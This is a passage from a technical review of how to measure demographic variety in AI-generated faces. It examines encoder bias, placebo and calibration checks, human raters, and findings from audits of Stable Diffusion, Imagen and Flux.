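Here $g$ and $e_i$ also have length 1, and $a$ is the common part's share of the squared length. If the individual parts are unrelated, any two images in the group have similarity $a$. If the common part takes up 50% of the squared length for images of Black women and 30% for images of White women, the mean similarities will be 0.50 and 0.30, even if the individual parts are equally varied. An encoder trained to classify faces by race, like the one AlDahoul and colleagues used, is at particular risk of this problem because its training makes the vectors for faces of the same race more similar.

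An encoder can also spread one group's embeddings too widely, which would hide how similar that group's images are. An audit that finds no gap therefore needs the same checks as one that finds a large gap.

### Evidence from face recognition

Face recognition programs also compare embeddings. They report a match when the similarity between two faces is above a threshold, and a false positive is a match between two different people. NIST, the American standards agency, reported in 2019 that false positive rates often differed between demographic groups by factors of 10 to more than 100. It found such differences in many but not all of the programs it tested, and expected the differences to be smaller in the most accurate programs.

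A modest shift in average similarity can make false matches 100 times as common. Suppose the similarities between different people follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the threshold lies four standard deviations above the average, so that about 3 pairs in 100,000 match by mistake. Raising the average by 0.06 makes false matches about ten times as common, and raising it by 0.13 makes them about a hundred times as common. Shifts of that size would still be serious in a diversity audit, which compares the averages directly.

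*Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) reports similarity scores from ArcFace, a face recognition encoder, for photographs of Caucasian, African American and Asian people. In all three groups, pairs of different women had higher scores than pairs of different men. An auditor who used ArcFace on these photographs would find the women more alike than the men, even though no image generator was involved.

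Two photographs of the same woman, meanwhile, tended to have lower similarity than two photographs of the same man. The study combines both facts in a statistic called d-prime, which measures how well an encoder separates "same person" from "different people". In its usual form it is

$$d'=\frac{\mu_{\text{same}}-\mu_{\text{different}}}{\sqrt{(\sigma_{\text{same}}^2+\sigma_{\text{different}}^2)/2}}$$

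where $\mu$ is the average similarity and $\sigma$ the standard deviation for each kind of pair. ArcFace's d-prime was lower for women in every group. An auditor who has several photographs of each person can compute d-prime by group before generating anything, and a much lower value for one group is a reason to choose another encoder.

Face recognition programs are also more likely to confuse two strangers who share a race and gender, as tests of one commercial program showed in 2019. *Quantifying the Extent to Which Race and Gender Features Determine Identity* (2020) explains why developers have seldom treated this as a fault. When a program compares one face with one other, shared race and gender alone rarely push false matches to an unacceptable level. In searches of large databases, however, the small increase per comparison adds up, especially if most people in the database belong to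 one group. The increase always adds up in a diversity audit too, because every pair comes from one group.

Less is known about general-purpose encoders such as CLIP. Jaiswal, Arjaria and colleagues (2026) warn in *T2I-BiasBench* that biases CLIP absorbed from web data can carry over into evaluations that rely on it. Balestri cites a finding that suggests how, which is that CLIP tends to label race or gender for faces that are not White and male. If the label takes up part of the embedding, it acts like the common part $g$ and makes the labeled groups look more uniform. But that finding concerns which words CLIP attaches to a face, not how closely each group's embeddings cluster. NIST's figures are for face recognition products from seven years ago. Neither source provides a correction for the encoder an auditor will download today, so the auditor has to measure that encoder directly.

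### The case of ChatGPT's stories

Research on text shows how hard it can be to tell a biased encoder from a biased generator. In *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous*, Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024) asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model behind ChatGPT, for 30-word texts about African, Asian, Hispanic and White American men and women. They used 13 formats, including stories, biographies and social media profiles, and collected 500 texts for each combination of format and group, or 52,000 in all. They turned the texts into embeddings with BERT, an older language encoder, and computed the cosine similarity of all 124,750 pairs of texts within each combination.

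Texts about each minority were more alike than texts about White Americans. Measured in standard deviations of the similarity scores, the gap was 0.33 for African Americans, 0.31 for Asian Americans and 0.18 for Hispanic Americans. Texts about women were more alike than texts about men by only 0.037. To give a sense of scale, if the scores followed a bell curve, a gap of 0.33 would mean that a random pair of texts about African Americans is more alike than a random pair about White Americans about 59% of the time. (The tiny p-values add little, because the analysis treats almost 13 million pairs as separate observations when they come from only 52,000 texts.)

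Lee and colleagues still found the racial gaps with all six alternative encoder settings, and the gaps remained at 0.34, 0.28 and 0.18 after they deleted every word that signalled race or gender. Subject matter explained part of the difference, since hardship and adversity were the main subject of 42% of the texts about African Americans and 4% of those about White Americans. But gaps also appeared when the prompt excluded that subject, and in stories about a chef cooking a special meal for a loved one.

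Six more encoder settings can't rule out encoder bias, however, if all the encoders learned from similarly stereotyped text. Lee and Lai (2024), in *Probability of Differentiation Reveals Brittleness of Homogeneity Bias in GPT-4*, therefore ran a study that needed no encoder. They asked GPT-4 to complete sentences with a word or short phrase, such as the sport that "an American person named Tanisha" is playing. There were 18 such situations and 15 names for each of the same eight groups, with 50 completions per name. The score was the probability that two randomly chosen answers differ:

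$$P_d=1-\sum_i p_i^2$$

where $p_i$ is the share of answers in category $i$. This is closely related to the order-2 Vendi Score. If identical answers have similarity 1 and all others 0, then $P_d$ equals 1 minus 1 divided by the order-2 score.

The racial pattern disappeared. White Americans had less varied answers than a minority in 8 to 10 of the 18 situations, depending on the comparison, and more varied answers in 8 to 10. Averaged over all 18, neither the racial differences nor the difference between men and women was distinguishable from zero. When Lee and Lai changed "person" to "individual" in the prompts, only 7 of 72 new confidence intervals contained the original effect, compared with the 60 or so they would have expected. They conclude that the bias is brittle and that earlier results may reflect the encoders.

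That count probably exaggerates the instability. The intervals around the effect sizes are about as narrow as they would be if each of the 1,000 bootstrap resamples counted as a separate observation. If so, a researcher could narrow them by drawing more resamples, without collecting new data. For sports, White Americans scored 0.72 and African Americans 0.67, with heavily overlapping intervals (0.64 to 0.79 and 0.57 to 0.75), yet the effect size is 1.31, with an interval from 1.22 to 1.41. Still, some of the reversals between situations are too large to dismiss. African Americans had much more varied ways of commuting than White Americans (0.40 against 0.13), while White Americans had more varied phone apps than Asian Americans (0.65 against 0.45).

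The follow-up also doesn't isolate the encoder's effect. Single-word answers leave out most of what could make two stories alike, including plot, tone and sentence structure. A direct test would score the original stories without an encoder. Lee and colleagues did something close to this in the first study, using a statistical model to sort their texts into 15 topics and checking how concentrated each group's texts were. By this measure, the texts about White Americans were the least varied, with the five most common topics covering 70% of them, compared with 68% for African Americans, 57% for Asian Americans and 54% for Hispanic Americans.

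Lee and Jeon (2025), in *Token Sampling Uncertainty Does Not Explain Homogeneity Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether the bias comes from how the models sample tokens. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a list of candidates with different probabilities. If the probabilities are concentrated on fewer tokens when the model writes about Black people, its stories about them should be more alike. Lee and Jeon tested this on six models with 200 templates for 30-word stories about Black and White men and women. They recorded the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens at each position and computed their entropy, a measure of uncertainty.

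For five of the six models, the encoder scored stories about Black people as more alike, by 0.013 to 0.042 in cosine similarity. It also scored stories about women as more alike for a slightly different set of five. But token uncertainty hardly differed between groups. No model showed a gender difference, and only two showed a clear racial one. When writing about Black people, DeepSeek-V3 had slightly lower token uncertainty and Chocolatine-Fusion-14B had higher. The two measures agree for both models, because DeepSeek-V3's stories about Black people were also more alike, and Chocolatine was the only model whose stories about them were less alike.

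Lee and Jeon conclude that the cause is probably what the models learned in training, and that raising the temperature is unlikely to help. But a biased encoder would explain their results equally well. They used only one encoder, and if it understates the differences between texts about Black people, it would produce exactly this pattern, with a gap in similarity and none in uncertainty. Uncertainty about tokens is also only a rough measure of variety in stories, because a model may give "determined" and "resolute" similar probabilities and tell the same story with either word.

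The evidence supports a narrower claim than the original title. Several encoders, applied to short texts by several models, usually give higher similarity scores to texts about racial minorities, and the labels do not account for this. However, topic counts show the opposite pattern, and nobody has shown that a reader would notice the difference. The gender gap measured with encoders was tiny, and among Asian and White Americans it changed direction from one encoder to another. Yet when Lee and Lai used broader prompts that weren't tied to one situation, men's answers were more varied than women's overall, in a comparison that used no encoder. This evidence does not justify treating the racial gap as established or the gender gap as negligible.

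### When the score measures something else

An encoder may treat groups alike and still respond to a property unrelated to the question. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, found an example in Liu's earlier study of Reddit, which had reported that conservatives' comments became more alike after late 2022. When Liu and Shu cut the same 20,000 comments to different lengths, the mean similarity under the encoder DeBERTa rose from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150, an increase eight times the size of the effect Liu had reported.

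They then ran a placebo test, replacing each comment with a random one of about the same length, drawn from any group and any month. This preserved only the comment lengths, yet it reproduced 81% of the difference between conservatives and liberals. When they compared only comments of similar length, the difference was no longer significant under any of their three encoders.

Liu and Shu also rated 31 published studies for exposure to this problem and judged the one by Lee and colleagues to be at risk because of its encoder. The rating means only that the conditions for an error are present. ChatGPT's texts averaged 27 words with a standard deviation of 2.7, so differences in length could affect the results much less than on Reddit.

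An auditor can adapt the placebo to images by matching on properties such as brightness, face size and background instead of length. For example, the auditor replaces each image in groups A and B with a random image from the pool of all groups that has about the same brightness and face size, then rescores both sets. If much of the gap remains, brightness and face size can produce that part of the gap without any difference in how varied the people are. The test needs no new images or embeddings.

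*T2I-BiasBench* has a different problem, because it measures the diversity of captions instead of images. Jaiswal and colleagues made 1,574 images with four generators, had a language model caption each one, and computed the Vendi Score from the captions. Scaled to run from 0 to 1, the score was between 0.63 and 0.94 for every generator and prompt. It was in this range even for the images Stable Diffusion 1.5 made from a prompt about a magazine cover with the most beautiful person in the world, although 97% of them showed fair skin and 74% showed a White person.

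Captions can differ in wording even when the pictures have the same content. "Young woman in red dress" and "model wearing crimson gown" could describe the same picture, but a similarity function that counts shared words gives them 0 because they have none in common. Jaiswal and colleagues write that varied captions can mask bias, and propose computing the score from image embeddings in future. That would remove the captions but bring back the question of whether the encoder treats groups alike.

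Image embeddings can also reflect parts of the picture that are irrelevant to the audit. Albuquerque and colleagues tried the Vendi Score with several image encoders. They found that Inception, an older encoder trained to classify objects, worked well for detecting generators that repeat nearly the same image. It worked poorly for measuring variety when something irrelevant changed too, such as the background behind the same animal. An auditor interested in faces should therefore crop the images to the face first.

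### Trying several encoders

The easiest check is to rescore the same images with other encoders. The encoders should have been trained for different tasks, because those with similar training may share a bias. A face recognition encoder, CLIP and an encoder trained on images without captions, such as DINOv2, are a better set than three versions of CLIP.

Raw similarity scores from different encoders will not be comparable. In Liu and Shu's data, two random comments had an average similarity of 0.92 under DeBERTa, 0.52 under BGE and 0.11 under mpnet. A gap of 0.05 between groups could be large for one encoder and small for another, so it is better to divide each gap by the standard deviation of that encoder's similarities, or to compare how the encoders rank the groups. If the ranking changes between encoders, the auditor should report the comparison as unresolved and not pick the encoder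 with the clearest result.

Liu and Shu show that it can be misleading to adjust for similarities that are all high by subtracting the average embedding from each embedding and rescaling the results to length 1. They reanalysed an experiment in which people wrote short stories with or without an idea from an AI system. The stories written with AI help were more alike under all three encoders, but the adjustment reversed this result under all three. These stories lay closer to the overall average, so the subtraction left only small remainders, which the rescaling magnified. The same could happen to the demographic group whose generated images lie closest to the overall average.

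### Comparing with photographs

Agreement between encoders shows that a gap doesn't depend on any one of them, but they could all share a bias. Reference photographs test for that. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), which re-examines a claim that language models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended questions, explains that some such comparison is always necessary because answers can be homogeneous only relative to a baseline. The original study compared answers to the same prompt with answers to different prompts, which is too easy a test. Two metaphors about time will be similar in language, topic, length and tone even if one is about a river and the other about a thief. Those shared features explain much of the similarity of about 0.7 that the study reported.

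Two portraits are likewise similar partly because both are portraits. The photographs should therefore match the generated images in framing, lighting and background as far as possible, and show people who agreed to this use. The auditor scores them with the same encoder and compares the results. Here is an invented example:

| Mean pairwise similarity | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
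| Generated images | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Reference photographs | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| Difference | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

The generated images of group A look much more alike than those of group B, but the same is true of the photographs. The generated images are more alike than the photographs by 0.10 for group A and by 0.03 for group B, so 0.07 of the 0.15 gap between the groups remains after subtracting the similarity of the photographs.

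The subtraction assumes that whatever makes group A's photographs more similar raises the similarity of its generated images by the same amount. The encoder might instead shrink all distances within group A by the same factor. The average distance (1 minus similarity) between photographs is 0.50 for group A and 0.58 for group B, so that factor would be 0.50/0.58, or 0.86. Dividing group A's generated distance of 0.40 by 0.86 gives 0.46, which is 0.09 below group B's 0.55. An auditor can't tell from these data which assumption is right, and so should report both results.

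The check also assumes that the encoder works the same way on generated and real faces. Generated portraits often share a polished look, and an encoder might respond to it more strongly in one group than in another.

An auditor can attribute 0.08 of the original gap to encoder bias only by assuming that the two sets of photographs are equally varied. That assumption may be wrong, since group A's photographs might all come from one university, or group A might have a narrower range of hair colours in real life. Without the assumption, the auditor can still say that the generator departs from these photographs more for group A than for group B, which is often the more useful finding.

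An auditor can test the encoder without assuming that real groups are equally varied. For each group, the auditor builds one set with ten photographs of each of ten people and another with two photographs of each of fifty people. The number of people is then five times higher in the second set for both groups. If the diversity score rises a lot from the first set to the second for one group but barely changes for the other, the encoder separates individuals better in the group with the larger rise.

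The remaining gap of 0.07 is calculated from four uncertain averages. If each has a standard error of 0.015 and the errors are independent, the gap has a standard error of 0.03 and a 95% interval from about 0.01 to 0.13. An auditor with only forty photographs per group may find that calibration makes a clear result unclear, because the uncalibrated result left out uncertainty that was already there.

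### Asking people

The last check is whether people see the difference. It is the most expensive, so it makes sense to save it for the comparisons that remain after the other checks. Albuquerque and colleagues reported that the Vendi Score agreed with human raters on 65% of comparisons overall and on 80% of the easiest quarter, where raters had counted at least five more variants in one set than in the other. The choice of encoder made little difference overall, though image-only encoders did best on the easy comparisons.

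Human judgements of variety can also differ from what was intended. Albuquerque and colleagues built a set of eight chairs meant to vary in material, but every rater counted only three or four kinds, because chairs described as metal, iron and aluminium look much the same. The same mismatch could occur with faces if an encoder registers small differences in skin texture that no viewer would notice.

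The raters in that study agreed closely. Five people judged each comparison, and Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was above 0.8 for every pair of generators. But the study had only 20 raters and no pictures of people, so it couldn't test whether raters judge their own group differently. People tend to see somewhat more variety in their own group than in others, so Korean and Norwegian raters could reasonably disagree about which of two sets of faces is more varied.

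Suppose raters from group A choose group A's images as the more varied set 60% of the time, and raters from group B do so 35% of the time. A panel that is 80% group A would then give group A's images 55% of the votes, while a panel that is 80% group B would give them 40%. The audit's finding about which set is more varied would therefore depend on the makeup of the panel.

Raters should therefore come from every group whose images they judge, and the auditor should report each group's answers separately before combining them. The auditor can also mix in the reference photographs, unlabeled, to check whether one set of raters also finds real members of a group more alike. If the raters still disagree, the auditor can ask them instead to count a named trait, such as headscarves.

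## What audits of generated people have found

Most of the evidence on how much variety image generators show among people comes from four audits. Two compare faces by race, one compares skin tones, and the oldest compares professions without scoring any demographic group. None scores real photographs of each group, which would be the best check for a biased encoder.

### Stable Bias and the range of people a model can draw

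Luccioni and colleagues designed *Stable Bias* in early 2023 to compare Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 2 and OpenAI's DALL-E 2. Besides their 2,040 images from identity prompts, they generated pictures of people in 146 professions, including 210 pictures of laboratory technicians from each model. They embedded every picture with BLIP, a model that answers questions about images, and asked it about the person's appearance so that the embedding would reflect the person more than the background.

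They then measured diversity as the entropy of the images across the twelve clusters, which can be at most 3.58 bits. The identity images from all three models scored 3.35 to 3.43, equivalent to an even spread over 10 or 11 clusters. The profession images scored 2.30 for Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.86 for Stable Diffusion 2 and 1.36 for DALL-E 2, equivalent to about 4.9, 3.6 and 2.6 clusters. CLIP embeddings gave the same ranking of the models.

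So all three models could draw a wide range of people when the prompts specified it, but they drew a much narrower range otherwise, and DALL-E 2's was the narrowest. This finding is about representation. The prompts supplied the variety in the identity images, so the high entropy doesn't show that any model varied its images of a particular group, such as Black women.

One of their tools, still useful for a diversity audit, finds the faces in a set, lines them up and averages them into one picture. The average looks like a sharp portrait if the faces are alike and blurs if they differ. An auditor can make one for each group in a few minutes, without choosing a similarity function. The average will also look sharp if every face has the same pose and lighting, so auditors can use it to spot sameness but not to score diversity.

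### White faces varied most in Stable Diffusion XL

AlDahoul and colleagues compared 1,000 generated images per race and found that White faces resembled one another the least and Middle Eastern faces the most.

They tested the differences with t-tests on the 1,000 per-image averages. This isn't quite right, because the test assumes that the averages are independent, and every pair of images contributes to two of them. With samples this large, though, the encoder is a more serious concern than chance variation in the seeds.

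They write that the embeddings came from their racial classifier, which sounds like a network trained to sort faces by race. But the classifier has three stages:

1. A face detector finds the face and crops the picture.
2. A network called VGGFace turns the face into an embedding.
3. A support vector machine, which learns boundaries between categories, assigns a race and a gender.

The similarity scores almost certainly come from the second stage, because the third produces labels rather than embeddings. VGGFace was trained on millions of celebrity photographs collected for recognising individuals. AlDahoul and colleagues trained only the third stage on race.

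This removes the objection that training on race pushed each group's faces together. But if the celebrities in VGGFace's training data were mostly White, its embeddings could still make White faces appear more varied than others, however Stable Diffusion XL drew them. AlDahoul and colleagues had already embedded tens of thousands of real faces from FairFace, a dataset with race labels, to train their classifier. Measuring how varied those faces appeared within each race would have shown how much of the pattern comes from the encoder.

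### What the fine-tuning adds

Their remedy gives some indirect evidence on the same point. They fine-tuned the model on roughly 16,000 Flickr portraits, sorted by race with their classifier, and generated new images. Similarity fell for every race, most of all for Middle Eastern faces (from 0.61 to 0.41) and Latinx faces (from 0.54 to 0.39).

If those were the two largest falls, similarity fell by at most 0.15 among White faces and by 0.20 among Middle Eastern faces, so the gap between the two groups narrowed by at least 0.05. An encoder that adds a fixed amount of similarity to Middle Eastern faces would have added the same amount before and after the fine-tuning, so it can't explain the narrowing.

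An encoder that shrinks all Middle Eastern distances by a fixed factor can't explain the whole gap either. The average distance between Middle Eastern faces grew by 51%, from 0.39 to 0.59. White faces started out further apart than Latinx faces, with an average distance of more than 0.46, and that distance grew by at most 0.15, or less than 33%. At least part of the original gap must have come from the images.

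The Middle Eastern set may have gained variety because the fine-tuned model depicted a wider range of Middle Eastern people, or because it depicted more people whom viewers wouldn't take for Middle Eastern. Asking raters to label the new faces would help distinguish these explanations. The balance of men and women may also have shifted, which would affect the similarity scores because they are calculated across men and women together.

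### Skin tone

Wilson, Ghosh and Caliskan (2025), in *Bias Amplification in Stable Diffusion's Representation of Stigma Through Skin Tones*, measured only skin tone, so they didn't need an encoder. They generated 50 images of each of 93 stigmatized identities with Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1 and XL. The identities came from a list used in psychology and included illnesses, disabilities, religions and seven ethnic groups. Every prompt specified a front-facing photo in daylight against a neutral background. For comparison, one more prompt specified "a person" without naming an identity.

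A program located the skin in each image and calculated its colour. The researchers then measured how far each image's skin tone was from the average for its prompt, using ΔE, a measure of how different two colours look to people. It runs from 0 for identical colours to 100 for opposites such as black and white. According to a study of colour matching for face transplants, skin tones with a ΔE below 5 look very similar or indistinguishable.

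| Average ΔE | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Stable Diffusion XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A person", no identity named | 7.98 | 8.39 | 4.79 |
| All 93 identities | 8.17 | 8.37 | 4.56 |
| The seven ethnic groups | 7.18 | 7.92 | 5.04 |

The clearest result, shown in the last column, is that skin tone varied much less in images from Stable Diffusion XL than in those from version 1.5. This held for every identity category and for prompts that named no identity. Lightness also varied less in the XL images than in three collections of real face photographs (a standard deviation of 8.2, against 10.1 to 12.0). This comparison is rough because the photographs were not matched to the prompts.

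The evidence that naming a stigmatized identity reduces variety is much weaker. Wilson and colleagues report that about 60% of the images of stigmatized people from versions 1.5 and 2.1, and 65% of those from XL, had a smaller ΔE than the average for "a person". But a few images with unusual skin tones can raise an average, so more than half the images in a set will often fall below the set's average. In version 1.5, 60% of the images fell below the average for "a person" even though the average for stigmatized identities was slightly higher (8.17 against 7.98). The two averages were nearly equal in the older versions and differed by about 5% in XL.

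The result for ethnicity depends on the version of Stable Diffusion, although Wilson and colleagues conclude that the model homogenizes skin tone more for racial and ethnic identities than for others. The ethnic groups were 10% less varied than "a person" in version 1.5 and 6% less varied in version 2.1, but 5% more varied in XL. In XL they were also more varied than seven of the other eleven categories of identity. Each baseline is one prompt with 50 images, so none of these small differences deserves much weight.

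The seven ethnic groups also don't include White people. The audit compares prompts that name a minority with prompts that don't specify race, so it can't show whether a model varies skin tone less for Black people than for White people. It did find that average lightness for the Black prompt fell from 45.9 in version 2.1 to 32.7 in XL, while the average over all prompts fell only from 59.6 to 57.5. That suggests a stronger stereotype of what a Black person looks like, but images can become darker on average without becoming more uniform.

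### Black faces in three newer models

In the most recent comparison of faces, Mucher and colleagues ran their 150 proxy prompts 100 times each on Imagen 4 Fast, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo and Flux Schnell, a model from the German company Black Forest Labs. They embedded all 45,000 images with CLIP, which responds to the whole picture. They also used InsightFace, a face-recognition encoder, to embed the images with a clearly detected face. Using both encoders helps to separate similarity in style from similarity in faces.

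Their score is the homogeneity gap, the average similarity of pairs within a group minus the average similarity between that group and the others:

$$G_A=\bar s_{\text{within }A}-\bar s_{A,\text{ others}}$$

Subtracting the second term makes models easier to compare, because some models produce more similar pictures overall than others. Stable Diffusion 3.5, for example, had an average CLIP similarity of 0.614, against 0.500 for Flux. But the subtraction also makes a group's score depend on how much it resembles the other groups. Suppose the faces in group A have an average similarity of 0.40 to one another and 0.20 to everyone else, while those in group B have 0.50 and 0.40. Group B is more uniform, but group A has the higher score, 0.20 against 0.10, because its faces look less like those in other groups.

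The algebra shows the same thing. If there are only two groups, both large, and $m_A$ and $m_B$ are their average embeddings (each scaled to length 1 before averaging), then with cosine similarity

$$G_A+G_B=\lVert m_A-m_B\rVert^2$$

Together, the two gaps measure only the distance between the groups' centres. Within-group similarity is the better score for a diversity audit, and the homogeneity gap is useful as a supplement.

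Black faces had the highest within-group similarity of any racial category in all three models. The facial homogeneity gap for Black faces was largest in Flux (0.110), even though Flux produced the most varied faces overall. For Asian faces, the gap was larger with CLIP than with the face encoder (0.106 against 0.083 in Imagen, and 0.088 against 0.065 in Stable Diffusion 3.5). Mucher and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the Asian images are more alike in style than in facial features. This interpretation needs some caution because the two encoders may not use the same scale.

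In Stable Diffusion 3.5, the facial gap was 0.107 for White faces and 0.065 for Asian faces. If similarity within groups explains the difference, the model generates White people with less variety than Asian people, the reverse of what AlDahoul and colleagues found in Stable Diffusion XL. But White faces may instead look less like the other groups than Asian faces do. The within-group averages would show which explanation is correct.

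Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, found that Indian, Latino and Middle Eastern faces overlap more in a race classifier's embedding space than White, Black and Asian faces do. If the same is true of other encoders, the first three groups will be fairly similar to one another, so they will tend to get small homogeneity gaps even if a model draws each group as near copies of one person.

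### What pooling the prompts could do

Mucher and colleagues grouped images by perceived race across all the prompts, which could partly explain why Black faces looked more uniform. Two images from the same prompt tend to be more alike than two from different prompts. If a model generates White people for nearly every prompt but Black people for only a few, a larger share of the pairs of Black faces will come from the same prompt, which makes those faces look more alike overall.

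If a group's images are spread evenly over $k$ prompts, about $1/k$ of its pairs share a prompt. If such pairs are 0.2 more similar than the rest, pooling raises the group's average similarity by 0.004 with 50 prompts, 0.04 with five, and 0.10 with two. The assumed 0.2 is probably high. The largest gaps Mucher and colleagues report for single prompts are for surnames in Imagen, such as 0.239 for Nguyen and 0.237 for Kim, and part of each gap exists because the people in those images are mostly Asian.

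Pooling is therefore unlikely to explain all of Flux's result, unless nearly all its Black faces came from two or three prompts. It could more easily explain Imagen's result, because Gemini labelled only 172 of Imagen's 15,000 images Black, and these could have come from a handful of surnames and cities. Researchers could check this with existing data by leaving out every pair from the same prompt, which would remove the effect. Comparing Black and White faces within each prompt would be better still, where a prompt produced enough of both.

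The result for the darkest skin is the least reliable of the set. In Imagen, faces with a lightness below 40 had an average facial similarity of 0.405, compared with 0.183 for those between 40 and 55. But only 40 images were in the darkest group, which is too few for a precise estimate, and they could all have come from one prompt.

The comparison between skin tones also mixes tone with race. Gemini labelled most of the faces below 40 as Black, while the lighter bands probably include people of several races, which would make them look more varied. Flux shows a less steep decline, from 0.342 in the darkest band to 0.251 in the lightest, but the same problem applies. Comparing darker and lighter faces among those perceived as Black would avoid it.

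Stable Diffusion 3.5 had the most varied skin tones of the three models, including within racial groups, but its faces were also the most similar on average. Its diversity ranking therefore depends on which of the two an audit measures.

### Nationality

Audits of nationality have mostly measured stereotypes. *ViSAGe* (Jha, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2024) used Stable Diffusion 1.4 to generate 15 images for each of 135 nationalities. Annotators marked which visual attributes they saw, choosing from known stereotypes of that nationality and an equal number of random attributes. The stereotypes were on average three times as likely to appear as the random attributes, and 27 times as likely for Nigerians. The lists of stereotypes ranged from one attribute for about 30 nationalities to 63 for Australians, so the figures for single countries are uncertain.

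These results can't replace a diversity score. Annotators saw "poor" in about half the images of Bangladeshis, which is a damaging stereotype, but a yes-or-no trait has the highest possible entropy when it appears in exactly half the images. Jha and colleagues also report a result that is closer to a measure of variety. The model leaned towards stereotyped depictions even when the prompt asked for something else, and the pull towards the stereotype was strongest in the default images of people from the Global South. A model that keeps producing one type when asked for another probably has a narrow range for that group, though nobody tested this with a within-group score.

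### Gender

There is little evidence on whether models generate less varied images of women than of men. AlDahoul and colleagues pooled the genders, Wilson and colleagues used prompts with the word "person", and Mucher and colleagues grouped images by race, skin tone and prompt.

*I don't see myself represented here at all (2024)* showed Stable Diffusion images to users, some of whom complained that the people in a set looked alike, and then measured the similarity within those sets. Similarity ranged from 0.62 to 0.79 for "Woman from Venezuela" and from 0.60 to 0.77 for a non-binary person from the UK. It was higher for plain "Person", at 0.67 to 0.83. The figures support the complaint that the images are repetitive, but not the idea that images of women or non-binary people are more repetitive than others. The paper gives no matching figure for men from Venezuela or the UK.

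An auditor could get a better answer from existing public images by comparing those generated from the same prompt. For *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color*, Ghosh and Caliskan (2023) used Stable Diffusion 2.1 to generate 50 images for each of 136 prompts, covering men, women and non-binary people from 27 countries. Their main analysis compared images from different prompts. For example, images of "a person" had an average CLIP similarity of 0.64 to images of men, 0.59 to images of women and 0.41 to images of non-binary people.

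Blank images must be removed before comparing the diversity of image sets. Stable Diffusion's safety filter replaced some of Ghosh and Caliskan's images with black squares, and they did not rerun any prompts. Because the squares are identical, they would make a set look more uniform. They are also unlikely to be spread evenly across groups. When Ghosh and Caliskan ran a detector for sexual content, it gave an average probability of 0.77 for images of Venezuelan women and 0.16 for images of British women.

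*Aesthetics as Structural Harm (2026)* studied faces from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 3.5. In version 3.5, even when the prompt didn't mention attractiveness, women's faces were closer in CLIP's embedding space to faces prompted as attractive, and men's were closer to faces prompted as unattractive. The researchers also looked through the images and describe a narrowing of age. A model that makes every woman young and pretty probably produces less varied images of women, which an auditor could test by comparing the spread of perceived ages for women and men.

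### Newer models

The larger audits of recent models mostly measure how often each group appears. Wei and colleagues generated 56,000 faces with eight models, four from Western developers and four from Chinese ones. People aged 20 to 39 made up over 80% of the faces in six of the eight models. Young Black women made up 1.3% on average, about a quarter of the share the researchers calculated for an unbiased generator. The narrow age range limits variety in every group, but the study doesn't compare how much faces vary within each group.

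Balestri likewise counted who appears in images from Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5. Nearly all the people looked White, so there were too few people of any other race for a useful comparison of variety. Choi and colleagues measured concentration within groups on GPT Image-1, Imagen 4 and Flux.2 Pro, but they used images of cars and laptops. The most recent evidence on faces is still the audit by Mucher and colleagues, who tested fast versions of their models to save money, and the full versions may behave differently.

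### Where the audits agree and conflict

| Audit | Models | Sample | Measure | Main result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luccioni and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2, DALL-E 2 | 2,040 identity images, plus 146 professions | Entropy over clusters of BLIP embeddings | Profession images less varied than identity images | No score for any group |
| AlDahoul and colleagues | Stable Diffusion XL | 1,000 images per race | Mean similarity of face embeddings | White faces most varied, Middle Eastern least | No reference photographs, genders pooled |
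| Wilson and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1 and XL | 50 images per identity | ΔE of skin tone | XL least varied; effect of naming ethnicity changes direction | One baseline prompt, no White prompt |
| Mucher and colleagues | Imagen 4 Fast, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, Flux Schnell | 100 images for each of 150 prompts | Similarity and homogeneity gap, two encoders | Black faces most alike in all three models | Prompts pooled, few Black faces in Imagen |

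Similarity scores from different audits can't be compared directly, because each encoder has its own scale. When Ghosh and Caliskan had people label pairs of images, "very similar" mostly corresponded to CLIP scores between 0.63 and 0.80. That range doesn't apply to the 0.61 that AlDahoul and colleagues got from VGGFace.

Both audits of faces by race found that the most uniform group was not White, in four models from three developers. They differ on which group it was, partly because they used different categories. Mucher and colleagues had no category for Middle Eastern faces, which were the most uniform in the other audit. In Stable Diffusion XL, Black faces varied more than Middle Eastern ones, so Black faces are not the most uniform in every model.

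The evidence on White faces is mixed. They were the most varied in Stable Diffusion XL, but the large gap in Stable Diffusion 3.5 suggests that they may not be the most varied there. The two audits differ in the model, prompts, encoder, score and method of grouping images, and any of these could explain the conflict. Running the AlDahoul prompts on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and scoring the images with both encoders would help narrow down the cause with little extra work. For now, it is reasonable to expect that a model will draw some minority groups with less variety than White people, but not to assume which groups, or that White people will be the most varied.

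### Which explanations researchers have tested

Training data is the best-supported explanation. AlDahoul and colleagues made a model's faces more varied by fine-tuning it on a small number of new photographs. The Middle Eastern faces improved the most, although that group had the fewest photographs, at 1,551. The model could therefore draw more varied Middle Eastern faces once it had suitable examples. This doesn't prove that the original training images lacked variety, because fine-tuning could help even if the problem had another cause. To test that, researchers would have to measure how many images of each group the original data contained and how varied they were, then check whether either measure predicts the variety of the output.

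Captions could matter as much as the photographs. Every portrait used in the fine-tuning had a caption that named the person's race, such as "a photo of Middle Eastern person, looking at the camera". On the web, people may use the phrase "Middle Eastern man" mainly for pictures that are about a man's origin. The fine-tuning gave the model more varied photographs and also taught it to connect the phrase with them, so the results can't separate the effect of the photographs from that of the captions. Training one copy of the model on the portraits with race in the captions, and another on the same portraits without it, would separate the two effects.

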